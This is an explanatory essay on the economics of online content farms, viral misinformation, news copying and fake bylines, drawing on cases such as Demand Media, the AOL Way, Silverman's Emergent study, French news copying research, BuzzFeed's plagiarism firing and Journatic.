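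By the second quarter of 2010, Demand Media was producing more than 5,700 items a day, according to a company filing quoted in a freelancer's blog post, *Demand Media's Library* (2010). Its library then held about 2 million articles and 200,000 videos. Google searches accounted for 60% of eHow's pageviews, and Google's advertising and content deals supplied 29% of Demand Media's revenue in 2010. This dependence on Google hurt the company when Google changed its search rankings in 2011.

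### Writing for $15 an article

Demand Media had little trouble finding writers. In a passage of its share-sale filing quoted by Domain Incite, the company credited the weak labor market and newspaper layoffs. In his 2010 New York Times column *Plentiful Content, So Cheap*, David Carr reported that 7,000 regular contributors were bidding for the work.

A flat fee of $15 per article rewarded speed, as Gawker's old $12 fee had. In *Writers Explain What It's Like Toiling on the Content Farm*, Hiar (2010) interviewed an adjunct professor who made himself write at least three articles an hour, worth about $45, for three hours a day. The professor used a pen name and chose easy titles.

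Hiar also spoke to a graduate of a leading journalism program who took any title she could "remotely punch out quickly". "I was completely aware that I was writing crap," she said. She wrote "How to Massage a Dog That Is Emotionally Stressed" although she had never owned a dog. She wrote instructions for making gin at home and hoped nobody would follow them, because "they'll probably poison themselves".

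Several readers accused Hiar of choosing disgruntled writers. One commenter, who had a PhD in art history, reported making about $100 a day from about 30 hours' work a week, after a job breaking concrete for $14 an hour. Another had used Demand Media for quick cash between journalism jobs and called the resulting articles "crap", because "that's what they'll get for $15". These accounts aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that the same fee could be decent pay for a fast writer and poor pay for a careful one.

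Concerns about writers' expertise are most serious for Demand Media's health articles, such as the advice on fitness, nutrition and illness on its site Livestrong.com. Center for Health Journalism's *Who's Writing Health Articles for Demand Media, Anyway?* (2010) profiled one contributor, Adam Cloe, an M.D./Ph.D. student at the University of Chicago who worked in an Alzheimer's research lab. Cloe had written about gallstones, stomach surgery for obesity and hotels near the Minneapolis airport. He earned $30 for a 300-word article, which took him half an hour, and could write in the lab while watching proteins fold. The profile called his work readable but "not exactly in-depth".

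Cloe was probably better qualified than most contributors. The profile's author, who met him at a conference where he was staffing Livestrong's booth, doubted that many others had his scientific background. In a comment on Davis Shaver's 2010 MediaShift overview of content farms, a journalism graduate said she had written Livestrong articles on quitting smoking for $25 each. Neither case shows how accurate the site's medical advice was. Experts would need to check a sample of the articles to determine that.

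The copy editors were supposed to catch mistakes. Jessanne Collins, a magazine editor, took the job one summer and described it in *My Summer on the Content Farm*, published in The Awl. The company first rejected her application, apparently because her résumé listed her as a "copy editor" and the company wanted people who had been managing editors or something similar. She changed the résumé to show her current title, managing editor, and got a positive reply within a day.

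Collins then received 40 pages of sometimes contradictory instructions, which she had to read unpaid. For $3.50 an article, she was to correct the prose, check facts, look for plagiarism and cut "fluff". If an article was a mess, she was to send it back with polite comments and review the revision. Her first assignment, on crafts for preschoolers, took days because she had to ask the writer which way up a paper plate should be. She spent at least half an hour on each article, so she earned about $7 an hour, although the company's automated reply to her second application had told her to expect $20 to $30. She quit after three articles, having earned $10.50.

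Freelancers who came to rely on Demand Media had no guarantee of work. When the company cut back in 2011, a former writer complained in Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) that it "kept pretending everything was fine while titles were drying up".

### Open submissions and competitions

Other content farms moved more of the risk to the writer. Associated Content, which Yahoo bought in 2010 for more than $100 million, had over 380,000 contributors. Anyone could join without applying, and its editors reviewed more than 50,000 items a month. The company used an algorithm to find profitable assignments but disclosed little about how the algorithm worked. Hiar found that payments could be as low as five cents. One contributor reported typical offers of $8 to $25 an article for selected writers, plus a payment based on pageviews.

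Seed, a freelance platform owned by the internet company AOL, worked more like a competition. A Demand Media writer could claim a title, but several people might write the same article for Seed and only one would sell it, leaving the others unpaid. One request offered $205 for 1,000 words on post-traumatic stress among military doctors and nurses. The adjunct professor who wrote for Demand Media submitted three articles to Seed, sold one for $30 and stopped.

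Examiner.com let contributors choose their own topics within a category, such as celebrity dogs in New York, instead of assigning topics by algorithm. In 2010 it had about 42,000 contributors and was publishing more than 90,000 items a month. A content farm could therefore publish at this scale without predicting the value of each title, provided it paid writers mainly by results.

### The AOL Way

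AOL was a more conventional publisher than Demand Media. It had made most of its money selling dial-up internet access, and as that business shrank it was trying to support itself through advertising. It employed about 500 full-time journalists, some from leading newspapers, as well as freelancers. Its chief executive, Tim Armstrong, had invested early in Associated Content.

In February 2011, the news site Business Insider published "The AOL Way", a leaked 58-page plan for AOL's editorial operations. Under the plan, editors would start by identifying topics in high demand and would estimate an article's traffic and revenue before commissioning it. Staff writers would produce five to ten items a day, which allows 48 to 96 minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

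AOL's plan gave editors four considerations for deciding whether to cover something. *Audit Notes* (2011), a Columbia Journalism Review column, lists them in what it describes as AOL's order: traffic potential, revenue or profit, turnaround time and editorial integrity. A summary quoted by Asymco (2011) puts "edit quality" third and turnaround time last. Both versions put traffic and revenue first, though the slide may not have listed the considerations in order of priority.

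The numerical targets give a clearer idea of what AOL wanted. These are the figures in CBS News' *No Matter How Much Sausage AOL Grinds, Revenue Growth Will Be Tough*, with the cost per 1,000 views worked out from the first two rows:

| Measure | Early 2011 | Target for spring 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per item | $97 | $84 |
| Average views per item | 1,512 | 7,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 views | $64 | $12 |
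| Share of items checked with a search-optimization tool | 40% | 95% |

AOL planned to cut the cost of attracting 1,000 views by 81%, from $64 to $12, almost entirely through higher traffic. Cutting the cost per item to $84 without any increase in views would have lowered the cost per 1,000 views only to about $56. Demand Media's own sites earned $13.45 per 1,000 views in 2010. If AOL earned roughly the same, an average item was losing a lot of money at $64 and would make a small profit at $12. AOL's actual rate may have been different, since it sold advertising on different subjects.

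Reports differ on how many items AOL planned to publish. CBS News reported an increase from 31,000 to 40,000 a month, and Mitchell's *The AOL Way* (Fortune, 2011) gave 31,500 to 40,000. The Stranger's *Today in Digital Media* (2011) quoted 33,000 to 55,000. The Next Web's *Is AOL destroying journalism for page views?* (2011) reported a rise from 2,000 to 15,000 a day, or about 450,000 a month, which looks like a mistake.

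On Mitchell's figures, AOL's total monthly cost would rise only 10%, from $3.06 million to $3.36 million, while total views would have to grow almost sixfold in two months. Mitchell doubted such growth could last, because search engines could change their rankings at any time and readers might learn to avoid poor articles.

Armstrong had defended the use of search data before the leak. In CJR's *AOL and Its Algorithm* (2010), he called technology "a weapon for journalism" and said that AOL kept its advertising and editorial work separate. One AOL editor could use traffic data to rewrite the headline of an asparagus article that was getting fewer readers than expected, or to move a cooking video to a time of day when more people watched. The AOL Way went further, because revenue could determine whether an article was written.

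A writer at Engadget, which AOL owned, complained that the company saw content as "a commodity it can sell ads against", according to The Blog Herald's *The AOL Way Or The Highway?* Arianna Huffington began to dismantle the plan after AOL merged with The Huffington Post later in 2011, Adweek's *Arianna Huffington Is Completely Abandoning the "AOL Way"* reported. The document is therefore better evidence of what AOL's managers wanted than of how its newsrooms worked.

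### The case for cheap answers

Demand Media's executives said they were providing a service. Reese argued in We Media's *Demand Media* that the internet "overproduces Britney Spears" and has too little about how to unclog a toilet. Some writers made a related point in the comments on Shaver's overview. One wrote that newspapers had never published articles on identifying an HDMI cable, so content farms were not taking that work away from journalists.

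Roth thought some of Demand Media's output was worthless and none of it great, but still considered its guide to getting wasps out of a swimming pool pretty good. But the company didn't try to answer every question people asked. It favored those that advertisers would pay to appear beside, so "history of" titles did badly no matter how many people wanted to know the history.

Steven Kydd, who ran the company's freelance operation, told Carr that writers could pick subjects they knew well and produce five or six articles a day. That was probably true for someone like Cloe. But the journalism graduate could write about dog massage from the same list of titles, and the fee was the same whether or not a writer knew anything about the subject.

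Rosen (2009), a journalism professor at New York University, interviewed Richard Rosenblatt, Demand Media's chief executive, in December 2009. Rosen approved of using data to find out what people wanted to know, but he worried that good work might cost too much. He asked what would happen if the company limited its spending on an article to what the article would earn, but doing the job properly cost more.

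Rosenblatt first replied that the company made useful content that generally had to fit the economics of the internet. When Rosen asked again, Rosenblatt said that the company made only what it could produce responsibly within its cost structure. On that account, the company would not cover a subject that needed expensive research. The gin recipe suggests that it could also publish the article without the research.

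Rosenblatt also rejected the term "content farm", citing the company's editorial checks. He said it required outside sources, checked facts, removed thousands of substandard items a month and dropped more than 100 contributors a month. In response to the charge that it ran a digital sweatshop, he asked whether the term better described a typical newsroom or someone working their own hours in a living room.

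Collins' account confirms that many of these checks existed, but it also shows how the pay undermined them. To earn $20 an hour at $3.50 an article, an editor had to finish an article about every ten minutes, while Collins needed at least thirty minutes to follow the instructions.

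## How did false stories get through online newsrooms?

Demand Media had its articles checked, though it paid only $3.50 per article for the work. News sites chasing viral stories often published claims that nobody on their staff had checked, with only a link to another site as evidence. The best record of this practice is the journalist Craig Silverman's study for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, which CJR published in February 2015. It follows 113 rumors through 1,660 articles between August and December 2014.

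### How a claim passed from site to site

A claim usually began as a social media post or a thinly sourced report. One or two news sites wrote it up, often with a hedging word such as "reportedly". Other sites rewrote those articles and linked to them, and after a few rounds it was hard to tell where the claim had started. When evidence showed whether the claim was true, only some of the sites told their readers.

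On September 2, 2014, for example, The Washington Free Beacon cited unnamed officials in reporting that Islamist militias in Libya had seized nearly a dozen airliners, which terrorists might use in attacks. Silverman logged 19 stories that followed, and the claim reached four continents. By his count, only two articles added any reporting. Only the fact-checking site Snopes looked for evidence of whether the claim was true, and it found posts on an aviation forum indicating that at least some of the planes had left Tripoli weeks before the airport fell. Two months later, no evidence for the original report had emerged.

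Some journalists treated an earlier report as confirmation. Ashish Patel of the video news company NowThis News called this "third-party verification", meaning that if The New York Times had reported something, it was already verified. This works only if the first outlet checked the story. Twenty articles that rely on the same anonymous official provide no more evidence than one. When Silverman's team analyzed 655 hedged headlines, the most common hedge was a form of the word "report", which appeared in 29% of them. "Allege" and "rumor" each appeared in fewer than 5%.

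A hedge can also be lost when outlets rewrite a story. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020), an interview study about how research on human-computer interaction reaches the public, quotes an interviewee who had seen a single wire story turn into 20 or 30 slightly different rewrites. Sometimes, the interviewee said, the first article presented something as a possibility, and the follow-ups produced "a whole day of news cycle which wasn't true".

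Other claims came from hoax sites, which invented news stories to earn advertising revenue. In October 2014 one of them, National Report, claimed that London police had arrested the anonymous artist Banksy and that the BBC had confirmed his real name. The article linked only to the BBC's homepage, and the writer was presumably counting on readers not to click.

### The woman with three breasts

The rumor that misled the most headline writers in Silverman's sample was about a Florida massage therapist who called herself Jasmine Tridevil. According to Know Your Meme, she uploaded a YouTube video on August 10, 2014, in which she appeared to have three breasts, and started a Facebook page the next day. In mid-September she told an Orlando radio station that a surgeon had implanted the third breast for about $20,000. She said she wanted to be unattractive to men and hoped to get a reality show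 on MTV. She would not name the surgeon, saying she had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The Week's article, *Florida woman reportedly gets third breast surgically implanted* (DeMaria, 2014), attributed the story to the radio interview. On September 22 the blog Boing Boing left out "reportedly" in its headline, *Woman has third breast implanted* (2014), though its text still said that she "claims" to have had the operation. It quoted CBS Tampa Bay and credited The Week with finding the story. The quotations in both articles came from Tridevil, so the links added no independent evidence.

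The New York Post, BuzzFeed, The Daily Telegraph and the New York Daily News also covered the story. Snopes published *Jasmine Tridevil Has Three Breasts?* (2014) that Monday and updated it the next day. It said such outlets had not spoken to anyone who knew Tridevil, looked for photographs she had not supplied, or tried to find out her real name. Snopes looked up who had registered her website and found the name Alisha Hessler. A Tampa massage therapist of that name closely resembled Tridevil, and a listing for her business now described her as a "provider of internet hoaxes since 2014".

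The decisive evidence came on September 23, when the Tampa television station WTSP obtained an airport police report about a bag stolen from Hessler earlier that month. The recovered contents included a "3 breast prosthesis". Police had returned it to her on September 16, according to TheBlaze's *You Know That Story About the 'Three-Breasted' Woman?* (2014).

Much of this checking took little effort. BuzzFeed had reported that Tridevil would appear on the television program "Inside Edition". *Woman who claimed to have third breast added is fake* reported that Fox News asked the program, which replied that it was not interviewing her.

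The correction still reached fewer people than the original story. CJR's *We still don’t know how to stop misinformation online* (2014) counted almost 190,000 shares for the early stories and about a third as many for those that corrected them. BuzzFeed's first version, which was hedged in both headline and text, got more than 30,000 shares, while two later versions that called the story a hoax got just over 5,000 between them. At New York magazine, the count fell from more than 9,000 to 25. Part of the drop is due to age, because people mostly share articles in the first few hours and even a popular one fades after a day. Most people who saw the story in a social media feed saw it before the correction.

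### What Emergent measured

Silverman built a database called Emergent to follow such stories as they changed. He and a research assistant, Jocelyn Jurich, looked for rumors by searching Twitter for words such as "unverified" and by watching sites that track hoaxes. They then used Google News to find articles about each rumor. They coded each article's headline and text separately as asserting the claim, denying it, or repeating it with a hedge. Software revisited the articles every hour to record edits and new shares, according to Quartz's *One way to tell whether incredible news you read online is really true*. The researchers manually checked sites that the software could not read.

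Emergent's data do not measure how much of online news was false, because the team sought out doubtful claims. The data also miss outlets that ignored rumors. The New York Times, for instance, appears mainly with articles about claims that somebody had already confirmed or disproved. Silverman left out celebrity gossip, political claims and most sports, and he warned against using the data to rank outlets. The percentages below apply only to the rumor coverage he collected.

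Silverman had planned to give each article a single rating, but after a couple of weeks he found that headlines often did not match the text. This happened in 213 of the 1,660 articles (13%). Most of these mismatches were headlines that stated a rumor as fact above text that merely repeated it. Of the 113 rumors, 77 (68%) had at least one mismatched article. The second percentage is much higher because one such article is enough to count a rumor, even if all the other articles about it matched.

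In 2014, Vox reported that protesters in Hong Kong were using the "hands up, don't shoot" gesture from Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer had shot Michael Brown that August. In the article's third paragraph, Vox conceded that it was impossible to say whether the protesters were referring to Ferguson.

About a quarter of those 77 rumors turned out to be false, and slightly more than half were still unresolved when Silverman published. He combines the two groups and says that 52% of all the rumors had at least one "incorrect" pairing of headline and text. That figure is too high, since some of the unresolved rumors may have been true. Outlets demonstrably asserted a falsehood in this way for about 17% of the rumors. However, a headline that its article doesn't support is misleading even if the rumor later turns out to be true.

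A hedge in the article's text may do little to correct a misleading headline. Many people see only the headline in a feed, and Silverman cites a 2014 psychology experiment in which misleading headlines affected what readers remembered even after they had read the article.

### How often did outlets return to the story?

Silverman took six rumors that had been settled and checked whether each outlet had updated its article or published a new one:

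| Claim | Outcome | Days until settled | Outlets that covered it | Outlets that followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard will split in two | True | 1 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| A Florida woman got a third breast | False | 1 | 22 | 19 (86%) |
| Thieves stole the Batmobile from a film set | False | 1 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Islamic State (ISIS) captured a US weapons drop | True | 1 | 13 | 7 (54%) |
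| A mass grave in Mexico holds missing students | False | 9 | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Guards caught ISIS fighters at the US-Mexico border | False | 1 | 10 | 2 (20%) |

Together, the outlets followed up in 49 of 80 cases, or 61%. The study puts the overall rate at slightly better than half, but it misprints the figure for the third-breast story as 71.4%. It may also have missed a correction, because it lists The Week among the three outlets that never updated that story, although DeMaria's article carries an update dated September 23. Six rumors are too few to establish a general rate, so the range from 20% to 100% is more informative.

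Most outlets that returned to a rumor published a separate article and left the original online, where readers could still find it through a search. Digital publishers such as BuzzFeed and Mashable seemed more likely to revise the original. Outlets routinely revise online articles. *NewsEdits* (2022), which collected 1.2 million articles from 22 outlets, found a median of two updates per article. Technical difficulty therefore doesn't explain why so many false reports stayed unchanged.

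Even outlets that corrected a story put the correction in different places. In September 2014 Esquire wrongly reported that the sports channel ESPN was planning a panel on domestic violence with no women on it. According to CJR, Esquire rewrote its headline and explained the mistake at the top of the article. Philly.com also put a correction at the top but kept the false headline. Jezebel, the Gawker Media site, added "UPDATED" to its headline but put the correction at the end, after a passage mocking ESPN for something it had not done. Mic did not change its article.

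### Why publish before checking?

Ryan Grim, then the Washington bureau chief of The Huffington Post, told The New York Times that if a site is first with an unchecked story that gets millions of views and later proves false, "you still got those views". He considered this a problem and said "the incentives are all wrong".

Suppose a story will get 100,000 views if a site publishes it immediately, but only 30,000 if the site spends a day checking it and then reports what it finds. At $5 per 1,000 views, the delay costs $350, plus the reporter's time. If the story has an even chance of being false, checking saves money only when publishing an error would cost the site more than $700. A false story about a stranger's surgery probably wouldn't cost that much, but one that harms someone who can sue can cost far more. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the New York Post put two innocent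 spectators on its front page under the words "BAG MEN", and it later paid them an undisclosed settlement.

Checking a story can also make it less likely to spread. In September 2013 Gawker published a letter, taken from a clothing company's Facebook page, in which a grandfather disowned his daughter for throwing out her gay son. Gawker's headline presented the letter as real, while the text called it "unverified". Gawker's founder, Nick Denton, publicly questioned the letter in the comments. Neetzan Zimmerman, the site's specialist in viral posts, replied that people read such stories for "fleeting instances of joy or comfort" and that overthinking them was a great way to kill their viral potential. The post drew nearly 250,000 views, and by early 2015 nobody had established whether the letter was genuine.

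Silverman's data offer better evidence of an incentive to publish early than of an incentive to exaggerate. BuzzFeed's hedged first version of the third-breast story did far better than New York magazine's article, which stated the claim as fact, although BuzzFeed may have had more readers on social media. TheBlaze's cautious article about the missing Libyan airliners, whose headline began with "Report:", got 28,554 shares, while its later article that treated the theft as fact got 4,033.

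An outlet can also check a rumor and still publish first. When a picture of a pumpkin-spice Durex condom spread on Twitter that September, Heather Timmons of Quartz asked the company whether it was real before writing about it. She got an evasive answer, reported that, and was still first. Durex denied the product within hours, and Silverman counted 16 articles debunking the rumor and four that had passed it on. The story was just as funny when the condom was fake, so the correction was worth publishing in its own right. The same is probably true of the airport police report in the Tridevil case, which would help explain why 19 outlets returned to that story.

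Economists have modeled how news outlets choose between speed and accuracy. In Shahanaghi's *Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (2022), outlets benefit from being first and from being believed, and they make errors when they report a story without evidence. Competition causes some of these errors, but an outlet with no rivals also makes them because it cannot commit in advance to waiting for proof. In *The Newsroom Dilemma* (2023), Pant and Trombetta argue that competition can also improve reporting, since it may give outlets more reason to build a reputation. Both papers are theoretical, and Silverman did not measure how much revenue an outlet gained from a false story or how many readers it lost.

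### Staff cuts and ordinary mistakes

Smaller staffs could instead explain why false stories got through, because a newsroom that has laid off its copy editors will miss more errors, whatever its managers want. Emergent did not record staffing, so its data cannot rule this out. But large newsrooms also repeated rumors. The Washington Post published two articles that treated the claim about the Mexican grave as true before DNA tests disproved it.

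The same newsroom could behave differently from one story to the next. BuzzFeed corrected its article on the third breast but never returned to its two articles about ISIS fighters at the border, although officials denied that claim within a day. The stories were only two weeks apart, so a change in staff numbers is unlikely to explain the difference. Silverman suggests that partisanship kept some conservative outlets from reporting the officials' denial, but that doesn't explain why The New Republic, a liberal magazine, also failed to follow up. The Mexican story took nine days to settle, and some editors may have forgotten it by then.

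Newspapers also left errors uncorrected long before they chased viral stories. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, sent questionnaires to sources for 3,600 newspaper articles. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, about 70% replied and identified 2,615 factual errors. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles. Maier later wrote for Nieman Lab that 97% of the errors he studied at ten dailies went uncorrected, even though most US newspaper editors and reporters believed that detected errors were "always" corrected.

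The online outlets' 61% is not directly comparable with Maier's figure, although it looks good beside it. Sources had noticed the errors Maier counted, but editors may never have heard about many of them. The six rumors had all been settled in public, often with wide coverage. Maier's findings do show that online publishers inherited an old habit of poor correction.

Deadline pressure explains errors that reporters usually don't notice, such as a wrong date, better than it explains mismatched headlines. Someone who writes "reportedly" in an article knows the claim is unconfirmed, and adding the word to the headline takes no extra time. Some mismatches were innocent, since one person may write the article and another the headline, or an editor may update the text and forget the headline. Silverman's counts do not separate these cases from the deliberate ones.

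## How much of online news was copied, and who really wrote it?

The sites that passed on rumors in 2014 usually rewrote one another's articles. Many publishers saved themselves even that work and pasted in other people's sentences unchanged. Reusing someone else's work isn't always a fault, and it takes several forms:

- Quotation repeats someone's words and names the speaker. CNN did this in 2014 when it printed sentences from a BuzzFeed editor's memo in quotation marks.
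- Credited aggregation summarizes another outlet's story and names the outlet, as Boing Boing did when it credited The Week with finding the woman who claimed to have three breasts.
- Licensed agency copy is text that a publisher pays to reproduce. French newspapers that subscribe to the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) may print its reports in full.
- Uncredited verbatim copying reproduces text word for word without naming the source. A news site does this when it pastes in part of a government press release, which the government presumably welcomes.
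- Plagiarism presents someone else's words as the writer's own. The BuzzFeed memo concerned a writer who had done this with passages from Wikipedia.

Software can find matching passages, but a match shows only that somebody copied. To call the copying plagiarism, one also has to know whether the copier had permission and whether readers would have thought the copier wrote the words.

### A year of French news

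The most detailed measurement of copying comes from France. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020) examined what the main French news outlets published online in 2013. Their 2.55 million documents came from newspapers, broadcasters, online-only sites and the news agencies AFP and Reuters (French service). In the published abstract, they describe the copying as "substantial" but give no overall share. The figures below come from the April 2019 revision of their earlier discussion paper, which includes detailed percentages.

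The researchers first sorted the articles into events. A program gave each word in an article a weight, which was higher if the article used the word often and lower if many other articles used it. It then grouped articles with similar weights, and closed a group once a day had passed without a new article. The researchers kept groups with more than ten articles from at least two outlets. This left 25,215 events, with an average of 34 articles each.

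A second program put the articles about each event in order of publication and compared each one with everything that had appeared before it. The program looked for matching runs of five words and counted a passage as copied if at least 100 characters were identical, which is about the length of a sentence. It then calculated how much of the article was new:

originality rate = characters not published earlier in the event ÷ total characters

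If an article shared 1,500 of its 2,000 characters with earlier articles, its originality rate was 25%. The first article about an event scored 100% by definition.

A quarter of the stories appeared at a second outlet within about four minutes, and a tenth in under six seconds. Six seconds is too short for a person to read and rewrite a report, but a number of sites published AFP reports automatically. Outlets that took longer wrote more of their own text. The average originality rate was about 26% for the fastest 5% of articles and about 40% for the slowest.

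Overall, 32.6% of the text was original, so outlets published each original passage about three times on average. Half of the articles were at most 14% original. About 22% were entirely original, and 17% contained almost nothing new.

These results apply only to the third of articles that belonged to an event. Most of the others came from local newspapers and often covered matters that no other outlet did. When the researchers dropped the ten-article minimum, 47% of articles belonged to an event and the original share rose to nearly 39%.

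The one-third figure also makes French journalism look less honest than it was, because most of the copied text came from agencies that the outlets paid. Excluding agency text, 69.3% of the rest was original. Text copied from competing outlets made up about 16% of the average article. Cagé and colleagues still count agency copy as unoriginal, because a reader who finds the same AFP report on several sites learns nothing new after the first.

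They consider 16% a lower bound, because their program could not detect reworded copies. But the figure could also be too high, since two outlets that pasted in the same press release would look as if one had copied the other. This may have happened often, as about 85% of the events began with information that was already public, such as an announcement by the police or a company, and only 7% began with an outlet's own reporting.

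The outlets rarely gave credit. French law lets an outlet quote a competitor if it names the source, but only 3.4% of the articles named the competitor they had copied. The share stayed below 5% even among articles that were mostly copied.

### Did the copies take the readers?

Cagé and colleagues estimate that original text received between 45% and 61% of readers' attention. It would have received about a third if readers had chosen at random among the articles about an event.

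The researchers had daily visitor figures for many of the sites but no view counts for individual articles, so they used shares on Facebook and Twitter as a substitute. To check how well shares predict views, they obtained both figures for 17,314 articles that Le Monde published in 2017, and found that the most shared articles also tended to be the most viewed. They then compared articles about the same events, allowing for the outlet, the date and how early each article appeared. An article with an originality rate 50 percentage points higher than another's typically got about 40% more Facebook shares and 17% more activity on Twitter. They estimate that it also got about 45% more readers.

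Part of the explanation may be that the copies were incomplete. When one outlet copied another's article, it reproduced only about a quarter of the text on average. French online news readers could also compare outlets, because they used more than two on average. The outlets that copied least and were copied most had over four times as many daily visitors as those with the opposite pattern. This doesn't prove that originality attracted the readers, since a large newsroom with a famous name can afford to do more reporting.

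Copying could still pay. Copied text accounted for at least 39% of what people read, and it cost the copier very little.

### Splogs

While blog networks were paying a few dollars a post, other publishers filled their blogs without paying any writers. Their sites were known as splogs, short for "spam blogs". The Blog Herald's *Splogs died. AI content farms took their place* (2007, since updated) describes the method. A program subscribed to the RSS feeds of real blogs, which are files that list a site's new posts, often with the full text. It republished each post, sometimes within minutes. The owner then placed advertisements around the text, usually through Google's AdSense, and waited for visitors from search engines.

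Some splogs copied posts word for word. Others used "article-spinning" software, which replaced words with synonyms so that search engines would not detect the copy. Even crude substitution can defeat a test like the one in the French study, because changing every fifth word leaves no run of five words that matches the original. The results were often clumsy, a problem that language models have largely removed.

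Bloggers whose posts were copied could lose readers to the copies. Search engines often failed to identify which version came first, so the stolen copy might appear beside the original in search results or even above it.

Google earned money from spam blogs (splogs) even though they made its search results worse. Its search engine sent them visitors, and its AdSense program paid their owners part of the advertising revenue and kept the rest.

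Bloggers could leave less to copy by putting only excerpts in their feeds. Another proposed remedy was "nofollow", a label that marks links for search engines to ignore in their rankings. It did little to stop splogs, which depended on huge numbers of pages rather than on links from other sites.

### Forty-one copied passages at BuzzFeed

On July 23, 2014, Benny Johnson, BuzzFeed's viral politics editor, accused a rival site, the Independent Journal Review, of plagiarizing his post about George H. W. Bush's socks. Mediaite's *BuzzFeed Editor Fired over Plagiarism Charges, Apologizes on Twitter* reported that Johnson joked he would publish *The Old Man and the Sea* word for word under his own name, with a "hat tip" to Hemingway.

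Two anonymous Twitter users, @blippoblappo and @crushingbort, wondered whether Johnson had plagiarized anything himself. They typed phrases from his articles into Google and soon found matches. @blippoblappo told journalism students, in a conversation that Poynter (2014) published, that it took no training to see that Johnson had no "offhand knowledge" of North Korea's cell phone industry.

BuzzFeed's editor in chief, Ben Smith, initially defended Johnson as "one of the web's deeply original writers". The pair then posted more examples. Gawker's Trotter reported in *BuzzFeed Editor Benny Johnson Engaged In Even More Plagiarism* that Johnson had taken text from About.com, Wikipedia and National Review. Some of the new examples were patchwriting, or changing a few words while keeping the original's structure, but Smith told Poynter that three were serious plagiarism.

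BuzzFeed's editors then reviewed more than 500 of Johnson's posts and found 41 phrases or sentences copied word for word, about one for every twelve posts. They fired him, corrected the posts and listed all 41 in an *Editor's Note*. These figures cover a single writer whom people already suspected, so they don't show how much copying there was at BuzzFeed as a whole.

Traffic pressure might explain some of the copying. Interviewed for Talking Points Memo's *Meet The Anonymous Twitter Users Who Brought Down A BuzzFeed Editor*, @blippoblappo argued that BuzzFeed's emphasis on pageviews might encourage writers to cut corners and leave editors with too much to review. Johnson had been copying for more than a year and a half before anyone exposed him. BuzzFeed also had a long habit of borrowing, and CNN noted that some of its most popular material came from Reddit and other social networks.

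But Johnson had no obvious financial reason to copy. Unlike Gawker, BuzzFeed did not pay its reporters bonuses for traffic. It displayed writers' pageviews on leaderboards, but one of its editorial directors said these were only meant to encourage competition, according to WAN-IFRA, a newspaper industry association. Nobody has shown that Johnson was motivated by status either.

Johnson's own conduct may matter more than BuzzFeed's policies. He later worked for the Independent Journal Review, the site he had accused, and anonymous colleagues said he faced another plagiarism accusation there in 2015, according to iMediaEthics' *Benny Johnson fired from BuzzFeed in 2014, suspended by IJR*. A few months before the BuzzFeed case, CNN had found plagiarism in about 50 articles by one of its reporters. @blippoblappo thought the important difference was that CNN's own checks had caught the plagiarism,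 whereas two outsiders using a search engine had found BuzzFeed's.

The case provides better evidence about why publishers didn't look for copying. The search tool was free, but checking every article would take hours, and even @blippoblappo thought that was too much to ask of editors. Advertisers didn't demand it either. Digiday reported that ad buyers "barely batted an eye" at the news and argued that plagiarism often comes with publishing on the web. BuzzFeed fired Johnson anyway. It was trying to build a reputation for serious news at the time, and plagiarism could damage that reputation even if advertisers didn't leave.

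### Local news from the Philippines

Johnson used his own byline, but in 2012 several large US newspapers learned that they had published articles under invented names.

The articles came from Journatic, a Chicago company that the former television reporter Brian Timpone founded in 2006. It supplied newspapers with routine local news, such as arrests, house sales, school lunch menus and bowling scores. According to CJR's *Journatic busted for using fake bylines* (2012), Timpone said 140 workers in the Philippines retyped police reports and gathered data, which 200 US freelancers and 60 full-time staff assembled into stories. He claimed Journatic could deliver 40 stories in the time a local reporter took to write six or seven.

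Ryan Smith, a Chicago freelancer who edited and wrote for the company, took his concerns to the public radio program This American Life, whose producer Sarah Koenig investigated the company in a segment called *Forgive us our Press Passes*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Are low-paid Filipino researchers the answer to US newspaper woes?* (2012) reported that the Filipino workers earned 35 to 40 cents a story. At $5 per 1,000 views, 70 views would cover a 35-cent payment, although the company also had to pay for the American editing. Smith earned $10 an hour without benefits.

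Journatic and its clients denied that the Filipino workers wrote the articles. They said these workers only assembled information "in paragraph form", perhaps with an opening sentence, and that Americans did the writing. But one worker, speaking anonymously, said yes when Koenig asked whether he wrote whole stories. The two accounts may not differ much if the workers had already arranged the facts in paragraphs.

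The Chicago Tribune's parent company invested in Journatic in April 2012 and hired it to produce TribLocal, a group of 90 suburban websites and 22 weekly print editions. A Tribune executive, Brad Moore, told Koenig that TribLocal's 40 staff had produced too little to draw the traffic the company wanted. The Tribune laid off about 20 of them, and output tripled. Smith told Poynter (2012) that this was "pink slime" journalism, after a cheap beef filler that shoppers had been eating unknowingly. Like "slop", the name compares bad publishing to bad food, though Smith was complaining about work by people.

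### "Chad King" and other invented reporters

Journatic's software had a "Select Alias" button that supplied American-sounding names, such as Jenny Cox and Glenda Smith, for use as fake bylines. Some AI-generated sites now use fake bylines too.

Timpone gave two reasons for the aliases. He told Poynter that an article had needed a byline to appear in Google News, and that repeating the names of the few editors who assembled the stories made no sense. He also did not want a "$12 an hour copywriter" to face homeowners who complained, some through lawyers, about BlockShopper, Journatic's sister site. BlockShopper published who had bought which house and for how much.

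Smith thought the real purpose was to hide that outsiders were writing the local news. Another employee said reporters had to introduce themselves as calling for the newspaper and get a phone number with a local area code. Timpone replied that clients decided how the writers identified themselves. When Smith was writing about a student for the Houston Chronicle, a school principal invited him to visit the next day. Smith had to put the principal off because he was in Chicago, about 1,000 miles away.

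Both explanations could be true. If Timpone's account of Google News is right, a requirement meant to show readers who wrote an article gave the company a reason to invent authors.

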